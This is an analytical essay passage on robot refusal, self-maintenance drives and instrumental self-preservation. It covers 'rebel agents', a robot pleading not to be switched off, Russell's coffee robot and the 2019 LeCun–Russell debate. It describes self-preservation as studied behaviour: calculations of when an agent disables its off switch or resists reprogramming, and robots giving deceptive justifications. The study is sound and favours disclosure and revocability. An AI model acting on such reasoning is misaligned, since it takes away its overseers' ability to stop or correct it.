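Briggs and Scheutz offered this as a proof of concept and had yet to test it systematically. *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'*, a later paper by Briggs, Williams and colleagues, concentrates on commands that violate norms and could harm humans. The case for refusing is stronger there, because a principal who can accept the loss of a robot can't consent to an injury on a bystander's behalf.

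In *AI Rebel Agents*, Alexandra Coman and David Aha (2018) use the broader and more provocative term "rebel agent" for an agent that can oppose the goals or plans assigned to it, or the attitudes or behaviour of other agents. They argue that such agents could serve ethics and safety, help to get tasks done correctly, and contribute different points of view. A robot that points out a mistake in its instructions but still carries them out could count as a rebel, as could one that flatly refuses, so the term doesn't specify whether the robot or its operator has the final say.

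Two parts of Aha and Coman's proposal deserve more caution. *The AI Rebellion* includes self-actualization among the benefits of protest and rejection. This benefits the agent, and a robot could cite it against an order that is safe, legal and correct. Coman and Aha also discuss an agent's ability to produce narratives that justify its rebellion, "either sincerely or deceptively". An objection is useful to a principal because it may contain something the principal doesn't know. If the robot might be making its reasons up, the principal has to check every one of them.

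### Armed robots

In Scientific American's *Getting Robots to Say No*, Briggs credits Ronald Arkin with much of the initial research that brought robot ethics to public attention. Arkin has argued that armed military robots don't need self-preservation as a top priority, if they need it at all. A soldier who can't tell whether an approaching person is armed may shoot out of fear. A robot could wait until it was more certain, at the risk of being destroyed, and a commander could sacrifice it where sacrificing a soldier would be unacceptable.

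This argument is strong against letting a robot use force to save itself, but weaker against giving it any self-maintenance drive. An armed robot that drives off a ledge or runs out of power leaves a weapon for someone else to find, and the remote operators that Murphy and Woods described can't prevent every fall. A designer could keep protective responses such as braking at a drop or retreating from a fire, but forbid the robot to use its weapon to protect itself.

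Even then, instrumental self-preservation could lead a robot to shoot in self-defence, because it can't carry out an order to hold a bridge if it is destroyed. The rule against shooting in self-defence would have to cover this case. Waiting helps only if the robot recognises that it is uncertain. A robot that confidently mistakes a farmer for a soldier will shoot him even if it has no fear of being destroyed.

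### Pleas and escapes

A robot can influence whether someone switches it off even if it has no power to refuse. In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?*, Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) tested what happens when a robot pleads to be left on. Their 85 participants, nearly all students, each spent about ten minutes with a Nao robot, planning a week and answering questions about their preferences. The robot chatted and told jokes with some participants and kept strictly to the task with others. An experimenter in another room secretly controlled it.

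The experimenter then told the participants over a loudspeaker that they could switch the robot off if they liked. The robot begged 43 of them not to and said it was scared of the dark that would follow, and 13 of those people left it on. Of the 42 who heard no plea, only 1 left it on.

Those who did switch it off hesitated for an average of 10.0 seconds after a plea and 4.7 seconds without one. The longest delays came when a strictly businesslike robot suddenly begged:

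| Robot's earlier manner | Average hesitation with a plea | Average hesitation without a plea |
|---|---|---|
| Chatty | 6.2 s | 5.1 s |
| Businesslike | 14.4 s | 4.3 s |

Horstmann and colleagues had expected the chatty robot to have more effect. They suggest that the outburst clashed with people's impression of the robot as a machine. A few very long waits probably raised the 14.4-second average, since the standard deviation was 15.4 seconds. The averages also leave out everyone who never tried to switch the robot off, presumably the people it affected most.

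Of the 14 participants who left the robot on, eight said they felt sorry for it, and six said they didn't want to act against its will. But the robot had no fear or will of its own in this experiment, because researchers had written its lines. Its plea contained no information about what would happen if people switched it off. A warning that switching it off during an update would corrupt its software might cause just as much delay, but it would help the person decide.

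The result probably overstates how well a plea would work when someone has a reason to stop the robot. These participants had a choice and nothing to lose by leaving it on, but 30 of the 43 still switched it off. Direct instructions can also strongly counteract people's reluctance to act against a robot. Horstmann and colleagues describe an earlier experiment, modelled on Stanley Milgram's studies of obedience, in which every participant followed instructions to give a robot what they took to be the highest electric shock, although many were uncomfortable. An operator with a clear duty to press the button would presumably find a plea easier to ignore than these participants did, but a visitor or a patient at home, whom nobody has told what to do, might not.

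Robots in public places may also need protection from people who are not their principals. In *Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots* (2015), Brščić, Kidokoro and colleagues studied a robot in a Japanese shopping mall, where some children blocked its way, insulted it, or kicked and punched it. They used their observations to build a statistical model of when abuse was likely, based on how long an interaction had lasted, how many people were nearby, and whether any of them were taller than 1.4 metres, a rough way to tell adults from children. The robot combined this model with a simulation of pedestrians' next movements, and moved away, towards taller people, before the abuse began. The researchers reported that this reduced abuse in the mall.

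Moving away is a mild response, and none of the children had the authority to give the robot orders. The weakness is that a height cutoff of 1.4 metres can't distinguish a child who wants to kick the robot from one who is lost and needs help. It could also misclassify an adult in a wheelchair or a technician kneeling to reach the off switch. The mall's staff would need a way to stop the robot that works regardless of their apparent height.

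## What can justify a goal nobody assigned

The mall robot moved away from children who had no authority over it. A delivery robot that puts down a parcel to recharge, without being told to, is interrupting work that its principal assigned.

Suppose such a robot is crossing a large industrial site with 18 per cent of its charge left. The rest of the trip will use 12 percentage points, and reaching the charger nearest the recipient will use another 10. The robot could deliver the parcel, but it would run out of power before reaching that charger, and someone would have to collect the robot. Another dock is close by but can't take a loaded robot, so the robot leaves the parcel in a corridor and goes there to charge.

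A robot's designers could defend letting it recharge without being told to by saying that recharging serves the owner, that an autonomous robot may act on its own goals, or that the robot has something of its own to lose. Each defence would permit different behaviour.

### The owner's interest in a working machine

In *Challenges for Complete Creature Architectures*, the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks described his plans for robots he called creatures, such as the six-legged Attila. He wanted them to run for long periods without help in places not built for robots, and he expected each one to do a task useful to "whoever wanted the robots to exist". His unranked examples of what a robot might be doing include looking for a recharging station, delivering an object and cleaning the floor.

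On this view, the owner of the delivery robot has a standing interest in a machine that works, and recharging serves that interest even when nobody asks for it. A van driver has the same sort of permission to stop for fuel. This permission extends only as far as the owner's interest does, and urgent work can matter more than keeping the robot running, as in the search of a collapsed building described earlier. If the parcel holds a part for a stopped production line, the owner would rather have the robot deliver it, even if the robot then runs out of charge and has to be collected. A fixed threshold of 20 per cent would still send the robot to the dock, and the owner's interest wouldn't justify that.

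A robot can also carry out a drive perfectly without serving anyone. Brooks suggested defining a behaviour by the sensor readings the robot must maintain. To approach a charging outlet, for example, it must keep the outlet in view in every camera frame and never let the outlet's image shrink. An engineer could prove that a robot meets this definition without knowing what it had just left behind in the corridor. The definition doesn't include the owner's needs, which determine whether the robot should approach the outlet at all.

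Brooks's phrase also leaves out some of the people the robot affects. The delivery company wanted the robot to exist, while the sender and the recipient only want the parcel delivered. Recharging protects the company's property but can make them wait. The company's interest in the robot doesn't oblige its customers to accept that delay, but the company can tell them beforehand that a delivery may pause.

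### Fitness and the market

In *The point of view of a zoologist*, the Oxford zoologist David McFarland argued that an animal or machine that evolution or designers can modify in successive versions tends towards the best design for the "selective pressures (or market forces)" acting on those versions. He concluded that all successful robots must share certain features, chiefly ones concerning access to essential resources. In their 1993 book *Intelligent Behavior in Animals and Robots*, McFarland and Thomas Bösser compared a robot's viability in the market with an animal's biological fitness. A robot's design lasts if people keep buying the robot, much as an animal's design lasts if the animal leaves offspring. Wawerla similarly judged his robots by economic success, where a biologist would use reproductive success.

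This explains why so many robots recharge themselves. It is weaker as a justification, because a market responds to the costs that buyers notice and pay. Suppose each stranded robot costs its buyer 20 dollars and each abandoned parcel costs the recipient 5. Three designs might perform like this over 1,000 deliveries:

| Design | Parcels abandoned | Robots stranded | Cost to buyers | Cost to recipients | Total |
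|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 10 | 15 | $300 | $50 | $350 |
| Moderate | 30 | 3 | $60 | $150 | $210 |
| Cautious | 100 | 0 | $0 | $500 | $500 |

The moderate design is best for everyone taken together, but buyers who look only at their own costs would choose the cautious one, so its strong self-maintenance drive would spread. Complaints might eventually correct this if recipients could find out why their parcels were late.

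McFarland and Bösser relied on utility theory, which scores an action by the value of its consequences. In *Tin men in pinnies*, a review of the 1993 book, Benedict St Johnston asked how a robot could assess the consequences of a behaviour whose usefulness is emergent, meaning that it comes from the interaction of several simple parts. Steels's robots, for example, dimmed lamps without any rule for attacking them. Bad results can emerge in the same way. Twenty delivery robots might each leave for the dock at a sensible moment and all arrive at five o'clock, forming a queue that none of their calculations included. An owner therefore has to watch how a drive works in practice before concluding that it is worthwhile.

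### Does autonomy bring permission?

Luck and d'Inverno define an autonomous agent as one that generates its own goals, and they do so for a technical reason. An agent often gets its goals from another agent, which may have got them from a third. To avoid an infinite regress, Luck and colleagues need some agents that create goals instead of adopting them.

Autonomy in this sense refers to where a goal came from. Delivering the parcel was the sender's goal, while the goal of recharging came from the robot's energy motivation. The definition doesn't settle which goal should take priority. The greedy agent in the bank-robbery example is fully autonomous, but its autonomy doesn't justify taking the money.

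Luck and colleagues warn that strong autonomy could be very dangerous in a tank or a missile, and that independence from a user or designer can often be bad. They also point out that many jobs suited to software agents don't need autonomy. Strong autonomy, they write, is by definition impossible to control from outside, but a designer can still choose motivations that constrain the agent from within. This impossibility concerns the source of the robot's goals, so a technician could still take out the battery.

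People can easily confuse the different meanings of "autonomy". Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo (2007) observe that engineers often use it to mean that a machine is self-sufficient in some task. According to *Autonomy in Robots and Other Agents*, the term is used loosely in robotics, whereas in biology, ethics and law it means making one's own laws. A company that advertises an autonomous delivery robot is using the engineering meaning, but someone who then argues that the robot should be free to set its own priorities has switched to the legal and ethical one.

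In *Autonomy and Artificiality* (1993), Margaret Boden argues that autonomy comes in degrees along three dimensions. The first is how far a creature's behaviour depends on inner mechanisms shaped by its history, and not just on its present surroundings. The second is how far those mechanisms developed by themselves rather than being imposed from outside. The third is how far the creature can reflect on or selectively change them.

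The delivery robot could score differently on each of the three. With a factory-set charging threshold, it scores low on all of them. If it has learned from earlier trips that its battery drains faster in cold weather, it scores higher on the first. If it has also developed a habit of recharging before long errands, which nobody programmed, it scores higher on the second. If it can suspend its charging rule because a parcel is urgent, it scores higher on the third.

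An owner would probably welcome the third ability and worry about the second. Boden shows how a self-generated mechanism can be hard to understand with the example of a graphics program by Karl Sims, which made new images by randomly altering and combining the rules behind old ones. Sims could inspect the rule behind any image, but he often couldn't say why it produced that image. An engineer might likewise have a complete record of a robot's learned charging habit and still not know when the robot would next abandon a parcel. More autonomy in Boden's sense can therefore weaken the case for leaving the robot alone.

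Autonomy gives competent adults a kind of permission, since others have to let them make foolish choices about their own lives. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen, in *Once More Without Feeling*, calls this the morality of respect and distinguishes it from the morality of humanity, which is about promoting welfare. He asks whether there could be beings that only the morality of respect protects, because they direct their own lives. If a robot were such a being, its decision to recharge might deserve some respect even if it felt nothing. But this respect is owed to rational agents, and a robot doesn't become one by following a rule that compares its battery level with a threshold.

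Even a much more capable robot might not have the autonomy needed to justify goals of its own. In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Hakli and Mäkelä use the philosopher Alfred Mele's theory that autonomy depends partly on how an agent came to have its motives. They argue that being a product of engineering would undermine a robot's autonomy even if it had all the usual capacities of a moral agent. People didn't choose their hunger either, so the argument has to rest on the fact that an engineer deliberately chose the robot's motives, whereas no one chose ours. If that difference matters, a drive that the designer installed has the weakest claim to respect, and one that the robot developed unprompted has a slightly stronger claim.

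### When instructions stop working

According to McFarland's definition, as quoted by Wawerla, an autonomous agent's motivation and cognition must be organised so that no outside agent can learn enough to control it. The delivery robot fails this test as long as its dispatcher can read its threshold and predict when it will turn back. A delivery company shouldn't want to buy a robot that passes, because the company couldn't control it.

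In *The paradox of autonomy*, Alexander Riegler gives a similar warning for different reasons. He distinguishes machines that find their own subgoals in pursuit of an assigned goal from machines whose goals emerge from their own organisation. A planner that adds a charging stop to a delivery is of the first kind. Riegler thinks that personal service robots will need more and more autonomy to cope with unpredictable people, and that this will push designers towards the second kind. Such robots would no longer take instructions in the ordinary sense, because an instruction would trigger some change in them without specifying what the change would be.

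His reason is that designers and living things control different quantities. A designer looks at output, such as whether the parcel arrives, while an animal acts to keep its own inputs, such as blood sugar or temperature, within limits. A robot built on the animal pattern would treat the command "deliver now" as one more disturbance to those inputs. If being sent out with a low battery kept raising its energy deficit, it might respond in a way the dispatcher didn't intend, by waiting on the dock before every shift so that its battery was never low when the command came.

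Riegler adds that observers can't easily work out such a machine from its behaviour. A box with four inputs, four internal states and four outputs could have any of about 4 billion (4¹⁶) wirings, and he says an observer would have to test all of them against the record. But a designer who could set both the input and the internal state would need only 16 observations, one for each combination. The difficulty remains when the internal state is hidden, so his argument supports building robots that engineers can inspect more than it supports the conclusion that control must fail.

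Riegler also considers domestication as a possible solution. People have long used animals that have goals of their own, and a horse that stops to graze still carries its rider. But people managed to domesticate only 14 of 148 candidate mammal species. A species had to meet six conditions, including a pleasant disposition, a tendency not to panic and a social hierarchy that a human could take over. Riegler suggests that Asimov's laws might correspond to the pleasant disposition, but he doubts that robots will meet the conditions, since they don't share our evolutionary history. The comparison leaves out that engineers, unlike early farmers, can choose not to build a robot that needs taming.

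### Goals of a system that could fall apart

Some theorists of biology think the delivery robot has no goals of its own to defend. Di Paolo and Iizuka (2007), in *How (Not) to Model Autonomous Behaviour*, define an autonomous system as a set of processes that "actively generate and sustain an identity under precarious conditions". Each process must depend on at least one other in the set. *Precarious* means the separate processes would run down without the whole system, even if nothing else changed.

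A living cell meets the definition. Its membrane keeps certain chemicals concentrated inside, the reactions among those chemicals make more membrane, and if either stops, the other soon does too. *Adaptivity* (Barandiaran and Moreno, 2008) uses this mutual dependence to explain how anything can be good or bad for a system without an observer to judge it. The cell *must* move chemicals across its membrane because the other processes that keep it in existence depend on that movement.

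The delivery robot isn't precarious in this way. If its battery goes flat in the corridor, its motors and circuits don't decay for lack of power, and it will work again if someone plugs it in a month later. A dog would be dead after a month without food and water. Barandiaran and Moreno conclude that it is a machine's designers and users who judge whether it is working well or badly, according to the purpose they give it. On their view, a flat battery is bad for the delivery company rather than for the robot.

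This removes the robot's own claim and leaves the owner's interest as the only one of the three defences that fits present machines. Di Paolo and Iizuka list self-recharging among the loose senses in which roboticists call a machine autonomous, and say that an externally designed robot's goals remain its designer's. They also object to theories that explain behaviour as the satisfaction of internal demands, because the agent in these theories is just as obedient as in theories that make it respond to its surroundings. By that standard, a robot that recharges when its battery is low is no more autonomous than one that follows a dispatcher's orders.

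Luc Steels (1995), in *When are robots intelligent autonomous agents?*, set a weaker requirement. He related intelligence to whether a system's behaviour contributes to its self-maintenance. A robot can meet this requirement by recharging, without rebuilding itself. For the owner in the parcel case, this has the same drawback as the survivability measure described earlier, because delivering the parcel counts only if it helps the robot maintain itself.

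Biological theorists disagree about whether a robot could ever have goals of its own. Álvaro Moreno's group in San Sebastián doubts it, because robots are made of inert parts, whereas cells are made of molecules that are already active. In *Can evolutionary robotics generate simulation models of autopoiesis?*, Froese and Di Paolo (2008) accept this argument for metabolism but think that a self-sustaining organisation might arise elsewhere, for instance in the activity of a nervous system. They tried to model one with evolutionary robotics, a method that repeatedly selects and varies simulated controllers, and concluded that their model didn't meet all the requirements.

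Even if a robot met these conditions, that alone would not permit it to drop the parcel. A tapeworm is a precarious, self-sustaining system, and some things are good or bad for it, but its host has no duty to feed it. To conclude that the owner must allow something because it is good for the robot, we must also claim that the robot's good matters morally.

### Vulnerability as a source of care

Some researchers want to make robots more like living things because they expect people to benefit. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio (2019) proposed machines that regulate their own bodily condition to survive. Soft materials full of sensors would make the machines' bodies easier to damage and better at detecting damage. Man and Damasio argued that an agent in an unpredictable world should have self-preservation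 as its own overarching goal, and that a process resembling homeostasis might give it something like feelings that it could use to evaluate its actions.

In *Preventing antisocial robots*, Leonardo Christov-Moore and colleagues (2023) extended this to the treatment of others. They argued that work on artificial empathy has focused on recognising and displaying emotions. A machine that can do both but feels nothing resembles a sociopath, who may understand another person's distress without being moved by it. They proposed building a machine that is itself vulnerable and whose empathy includes an emotional response.

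Both papers are proposals, not experiments, and the step from vulnerability to care is the doubtful one. Suppose the robot's energy deficit is 0.8 and the parcel contains medicine for someone whose need is 0.6 on the same scale. Let the robot minimise this cost:

(own deficit)² + k × (other person's deficit)²

The weight k is how much the person's condition counts for the robot. If the robot recharges first, the person's deficit remains and counts as 0.36k. If it delivers first, its own deficit remains and counts as 0.64. The robot therefore delivers first only if k is above about 1.8. If k is zero, it recharges first, however accurately it reads the person's need.

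The first term in this formula comes from the robot's vulnerability. Care comes from the second term, which a designer has to add. The two can conflict. If the robot's deficit rises to 0.95, k has to exceed 2.5 for the robot to put delivering the medicine first, so the robot becomes less helpful as its deficit grows. A robot with only the second term would deliver the medicine every time.

Neither paper shows that a vulnerable machine would measure harm better than one with nothing at stake. A defender of the proposal could reply that a machine with nothing at stake has no basis for understanding harm, so its second term would measure the wrong thing. For example, it might count the medicine as delivered after leaving it outside a locked door. That is possible, but engineers can also correct a bad measure directly.

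The computer scientist Joanna Bryson argues that designers shouldn't create machines with interests to protect. In *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), she says that robots are property and that people determine their goals, directly or indirectly. If a robot could suffer from being sent out with a low battery, it would be because someone had built it that way. The owner would then have to weigh the robot's welfare against the recipient's every time, and attention that people owe to each other would go to a product. Makers can avoid this, for instance by backing up a robot's memory so that nothing irreplaceable is lost with the machine. In *Patiency Is Not a Virtue* (2018), she argues more generally that we are obliged not to build AI that we would have obligations to.

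Bryson's argument doesn't apply to an ordinary charging rule, because a battery reading isn't an interest. It is a strong objection to the vulnerable robot, provided a robot without feelings can do the same job. Christov-Moore and colleagues would deny that a robot without feelings can do the job safely. If they were right, owners would have to accept obligations to their robots in order to be safe around them. But they haven't shown that vulnerability is necessary for safety, and the obligations would begin as soon as a vulnerable robot existed, whether or not it turned out to be kind.

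### Conditions for a legitimate drive

Together, these views suggest four conditions that an unassigned drive should meet. The conditions concern its purpose, its limit, whether it is disclosed and whether people can revoke it.

The purpose condition comes from Brooks and requires that a drive serve the people responsible for the machine. Recharging meets it as long as the robot has more work to do. Bryson would agree with this condition. Man and Damasio would reject it as the whole justification, because they want survival to be a goal the machine holds for itself. Di Paolo and Barandiaran's side would accept it as engineering, but would add that a purpose set by others is not the robot's own.

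The drive also needs a limit, because the owner's interest in the robot's upkeep is limited. The delivery robot should charge enough to finish its round rather than automatically to 100 per cent, and it should continue its delivery when a delay would cost more than a rescue. Luck and colleagues could accept this limit, since they favour motivations that constrain an agent from within. McFarland's market comparison includes no limit beyond what customers will tolerate. The limit also fits badly with the vulnerability proposal, because a robot has little at stake if it readily ignores its own deficit whenever continuing the delivery would cost less.

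Disclosure means the principal knows that the drive exists, what triggers it and what work it can interrupt. Riegler quotes the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman's view that users gain power from "a clear predictive model of system performance". The delivery robot could provide this with a message such as "18 per cent charge, 22 needed, parcel left at door 12, back in forty minutes". Under the 2010 *Principles of Robotics*, which Bryson helped to write for a British research council, a robot's machine nature should similarly be transparent. Full disclosure conflicts with McFarland's definition of autonomy, under which an agent isn't autonomous if its owner knows enough to control it. Riegler would doubt that disclosure is achievable once a machine's goals emerge from its own organisation.

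Revocability means that the principal can suspend or remove the drive. The dispatcher who gets that message should be able to tell the robot to deliver the parcel and wait at the recipient's door for collection. Luck and colleagues describe research on adjustable autonomy, which people can increase or reduce, much as an employer gives a new employee more freedom as trust grows. One scheme measures an agent's autonomy by its share in making a decision. The robot has complete autonomy if it alone decides whether to recharge, less if it has to agree with the dispatcher, and none if it only follows commands. Luck and colleagues note that it is still unclear who should decide when to adjust this share, and how often anyone should check the agent's performance. Leaving that decision to the robot would defeat the purpose, because a robot with a faulty battery sensor would keep choosing to recharge.

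Bryson, Mogensen and Di Paolo differ most on what revoking a robot's goal would involve. Bryson's position depends on an owner being free to overrule or scrap a robot without wronging it. Mogensen describes beings with autonomy but no welfare. If such beings exist, overruling one would need its own justification. A system that is precarious in Di Paolo's sense consists of the processes that maintain it, so revoking its goal would end the system rather than just change a setting. The delivery robot doesn't raise this problem, because it can wait at the recipient's door with a flat battery until someone fetches it.

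## How self-preservation can arise without being built in

A robot might work out from its task that it should preserve itself. A dispatcher couldn't revoke that motive the way they can revoke a charging rule. If instrumental convergence is right, very different tasks would produce the same motive. One of the earliest examples was a hypothetical chess robot.

### The argument

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a robot could try to preserve itself even if no one built in that drive. A robot whose only goal is to win chess games will win no more of them if its owner unplugs it. If it compares possible futures, it will therefore rate the unplugged one very low and act to avoid it. Omohundro predicted that, without special precautions, such a robot would resist being turned off, try to copy itself onto other machines, and acquire resources without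 regard for anyone's safety.

Steve Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", although nobody installs them. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom found the word misleading. He points out that people don't have a drive to fill in their tax returns, but most have a reason to, because failing to would get in the way of their other goals.

The argument assumes that the robot ranks possible futures consistently. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a 2008 talk, Omohundro defends this assumption with a theorem from economics. Others can exploit an agent unless it acts as if it maximises expected utility, the sum of the values of possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. His example is someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. If each move costs 100 dollars, this person can spend 300 dollars and end up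 where they started. Omohundro expects self-improving systems to find and remove such flaws. Bostrom is more cautious about the related flaw of inconsistent beliefs, because an agent that never meets anyone who could exploit it loses little by keeping them. So outside pressure may not make every robot consistent, though a designer can still build one that is.

Bostrom's own version starts from a *final goal*, something an agent pursues for its own sake. If the goal extends into the future, an agent that still exists then can often help achieve it, which gives the agent a reason to keep existing. He argues similarly that an agent will often have reason to keep its goals unchanged, become more intelligent, improve its technology and acquire resources.

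He doesn't treat survival as the most basic of these. A software agent that can copy itself may have little reason to protect any particular copy or body, as long as something with the same goal carries on.

### The coffee robot

The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019) summarized the argument as "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A small decision problem with illustrative numbers shows what the argument assumes.

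A robot receives a reward of 1 for delivering a cup of coffee and nothing for anything else. There is a 5 per cent chance that someone will switch it off on the way. It can prevent this by disabling its off switch, which reduces its reward by 0.01.

- If it leaves the switch alone, its expected reward is 0.95 × 1 = 0.95.
- If it disables the switch, its expected reward is 1 − 0.01 = 0.99.

A robot that maximises expected reward will disable its off switch if being switched off would reduce that reward, even though the reward doesn't include survival. In Scientific American, Russell describes the wish to survive as a logical consequence of having a purpose, neither innate nor put there by people.

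More generally, disabling the switch is worthwhile when

p × V > c

where p is the chance of being switched off, V is the reward the robot would lose, and c is the cost of preventing it. In this case 0.05 is greater than 0.01. If the chance of being switched off were below 1 per cent, the robot would leave the switch alone.

That threshold gives less protection than it seems to, because the robot has most to gain from disabling the switch just when someone is about to use it. If the robot sees its operator walking towards it with a hand out, it will raise its estimate of p from 5 per cent to nearly 100, and disabling the switch will then be worth almost the whole value of the coffee.

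Adding a second robot reverses the result. Suppose the second robot has a 90 per cent chance of delivering the coffee if someone switches off the first. If the first robot leaves its switch alone, the chance that the coffee arrives is now 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.995, which is better than the 0.99 it gets by disabling the switch. This is Bostrom's point about copies, and it holds only if the first robot is rewarded when the coffee arrives, whichever robot brings it. If it is rewarded only for its own deliveries, the second robot gives it no reason to leave the switch alone.

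The same calculation applies to changing the robot's goal. If a technician reprograms it to bring tea, the coffee doesn't arrive, just as if the technician had switched it off. A planner that can foresee this has the same reason to prevent the reprogramming.

### The 2019 exchange

In September 2019, Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, shared an article in which he and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued that intelligence doesn't by itself produce a drive to dominate. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the Facebook discussion that followed, which Russell and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio joined.

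Russell described a coffee robot that a human might switch off, but that could press a button to switch off the human first. He said the robot would necessarily press the button, however small the chance of being switched off, even without any hatred or survival instinct. This is correct if pressing the button carries no penalty. With a penalty of 0.01, as above, the robot would press it only if the chance of being switched off were above 1 per cent.

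One of LeCun's replies was that the robot's self-preservation disappears once it has delivered the coffee, and its owner can then turn it off. He is right in this example, because after the delivery the robot has no more reward to gain and would lose 0.01 by disabling the switch.

But owners may need to stop a robot in the middle of a task, for instance because it is about to spill hot coffee on someone. Many tasks also have no end. Suppose the robot has to bring a coffee every morning, and its discount factor is 0.9 per day. The coffees are then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which adds up to 10. Removing a 5 per cent risk of being switched off for good before the first delivery is worth 0.5 to this robot, ten times as much as if it had to bring only one coffee.

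Even when a task has a clear end, an agent may doubt that it has finished. Bostrom imagines an agent that has made the 32 paperclips it was told to make and keeps checking the count. He assumes that checking uses up nothing the agent values. If it does, the motive to keep checking fades as the doubt shrinks. Suppose the coffee robot thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that it delivered the wrong cup, which it could correct if it stayed on, and its owner is certain to switch it off unless it disables the switch. If a correct delivery is worth 1, staying on is worth 0.02, so the robot would disable the switch even if doing so lost it 0.01. With less than 1 per cent doubt, it would not. LeCun's reply therefore works for short tasks that the robot can easily confirm, as long as nobody needs to interrupt them.

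LeCun also claimed that hardwired objectives drive behavior much more strongly than derived ones. If they didn't, he argued, non-social animals such as orangutans would try to dominate others. Nobody in the thread answered this argument directly.

For an agent that plans, LeCun's claim is not true in general, because either a derived motive or a hardwired drive can be stronger. The derived motive has strength p × V, which grows with the value of the task, while a hardwired drive is as strong as its designer makes it. LeCun has a better case with simpler machines. A robot derives a reason to protect its switch only if it can represent the switch and predict what happens when someone presses it. Walter's tortoises got away from obstacles without predicting anything. Orangutans show that an intelligent animal need not seek dominance, but a mostly solitary animal may have little to gain from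 it. They are weaker evidence about self-preservation, since evolution built that into them.

LeCun argued more broadly that designers would put safeguards into the robot's objective, as car makers fit brakes. For example, a penalty of 0.05 for disabling the off switch would reduce the value of that option from 0.99 to 0.94, just below the 0.95 for leaving the switch alone. But if the operator approaches and the risk of being switched off rises to 50 per cent, leaving the switch alone is worth only 0.50, and the robot disables it despite the penalty. A penalty of 1 would be enough to prevent this at any level of risk, as long as only one cup of coffee is at stake.

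Even a large penalty covers only the actions that the designer thought of, and a robot could take others, such as locking the kitchen door. *The shutdown problem* points out that future agents might make promises or threats, copy themselves to new servers, or block access to their power source. Richard Mallah, another participant in the 2019 thread, argued that there are too many such caveats to add each one to the objective.

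LeCun accepted that designers can't foresee every consequence, and concluded that people must be able to update a machine's objectives. He and Russell drew opposite lessons from Facebook, which had stopped maximising clicks on its posts. Russell thought the company had put the wrong objective into a powerful system, while LeCun saw an ordinary correction of a side effect. The example doesn't test the difficult case, because Facebook's ranking software presumably couldn't anticipate or prevent the change. An agent that could do both would have a reason to keep its old objective, as with the coffee robot and the tea.

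Zador objected that attacking people is rarely the best plan, because they may retaliate. In the coffee problem, suppose that disabling the switch adds a risk, q, that someone notices and stops the robot. Disabling it then has an expected reward of 0.99 − q, so the robot leaves the switch alone if q is above 4 per cent. Russell replied that he had correctly solved the problem he specified, and that changing the problem doesn't make the solution wrong. He was right that self-preservation doesn't need an instinct, but Zador's objection matters for predicting what a real robot will do. The risk of being noticed becomes less of a deterrent as robots get better at avoiding notice.

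LeCun added that essentially no AI system at the time was autonomous, since developers trained systems in advance and the systems then carried out their tasks without regard to the objective. This fairly described most systems in 2019, but it fits language-model agents less well because they choose their actions as they go. Researchers have since tested whether such agents resist shutdown.

Bengio thought the disagreement was about how much risk people would accept. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of getting a machine's values right, while Russell would not be when the stakes were existential.

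### Adding a drive to the coffee robot

A built-in drive affects when the coffee robot has a reason to stay on. The comparison below is this text's own illustration. It assumes that delivery is immediate, that switching the robot off is permanent, and that the robot scores zero once it is off.

One version of the robot has no self-maintenance drive. Another earns a bonus of 0.01 for every time step it is on. With a discount factor of 0.99, the bonus is worth 0.01 / (1 − 0.99) = 1 in total, as much as the coffee. A third version has no bonus but loses 0.01 for every step that its charge is low. It loses nothing if its battery is healthy and it always recharges in time, but its expected loss is 1 in total if the battery is so worn that the charge always counts as low.

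| Design | Lost if switched off before delivery | Lost if switched off after delivery | Pays 0.01 to remove a 5 per cent risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No drive | 1 | 0 | Before delivery only |
| Bonus for being on | 2 | 1 | Before and after |
| Low-charge penalty, healthy battery | 1 | 0 | Before delivery only |
| Low-charge penalty, worn battery | 0 | −1 | Never |

The bonus for each step is tiny compared with the reward for coffee, but the robot never finishes earning it. After a thousand steps, the bonuses still to come are worth a total of 1, the same as at the start, so LeCun's point that the motive ends with the task doesn't apply to this robot. A designer who raises the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999 to make the robot plan further ahead can strengthen the motive by accident, because the future bonuses are then worth 10. The rewards described earlier for reducing a deficit don't build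 up like this, because they stop when the battery is full.

The low-charge penalty has the opposite problem. With a worn battery, the robot gains 1 if someone switches it off after the delivery. If it can reach its own switch, it will press it, and if it can't, it has a reason to get someone else to. If each step also subtracts 0.01 from its reward and the coffee is worth less the later it arrives, then on trips longer than about 70 steps the robot does better by switching itself off at the start than by delivering the coffee. This robot won't resist its operator, but it may stop at a bad moment, such as halfway across a road.

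Scoring "off" at −1 would remove the worn-battery robot's reason to switch itself off. It would also give the healthy robot a reason to stay on after the delivery, since being switched off would now lower its score by 1. No single score for "off" works in both cases, because the expected score from staying on depends on the robot's condition.

### The alive bonus

Researchers who train simulated robots to walk often include a reward for staying upright, known as an *alive bonus*. In Gymnasium, a widely used library of simulations for reinforcement learning, the default is 1 point per time step for a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker, and 5 for a humanoid. The simulation ends a run early if the robot falls, which for the humanoid means that its torso drops below 1 metre. With a discount factor of 0.99, the humanoid's bonuses are worth up to 500 points in total.

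The bonus deals with the same problem as the worn battery. These simulations also subtract points for motor effort. Early in training, a robot that flails without getting anywhere could lose points at every step, and falling over would end the losses, so the bonus makes staying upright worth more than falling.

A fall and an operator's stop can look identical in the formula, since both end the robot's rewards. But the robot's own movements cause falls, and avoiding them is part of learning to walk. The simulation contains no operator or off switch, so the robot can't learn anything about either. Engineers also usually transfer only the trained controller to a physical robot, without the reward. If someone unplugs that robot, it stops, and its controller doesn't compare stopping with the rewards the robot might have earned.

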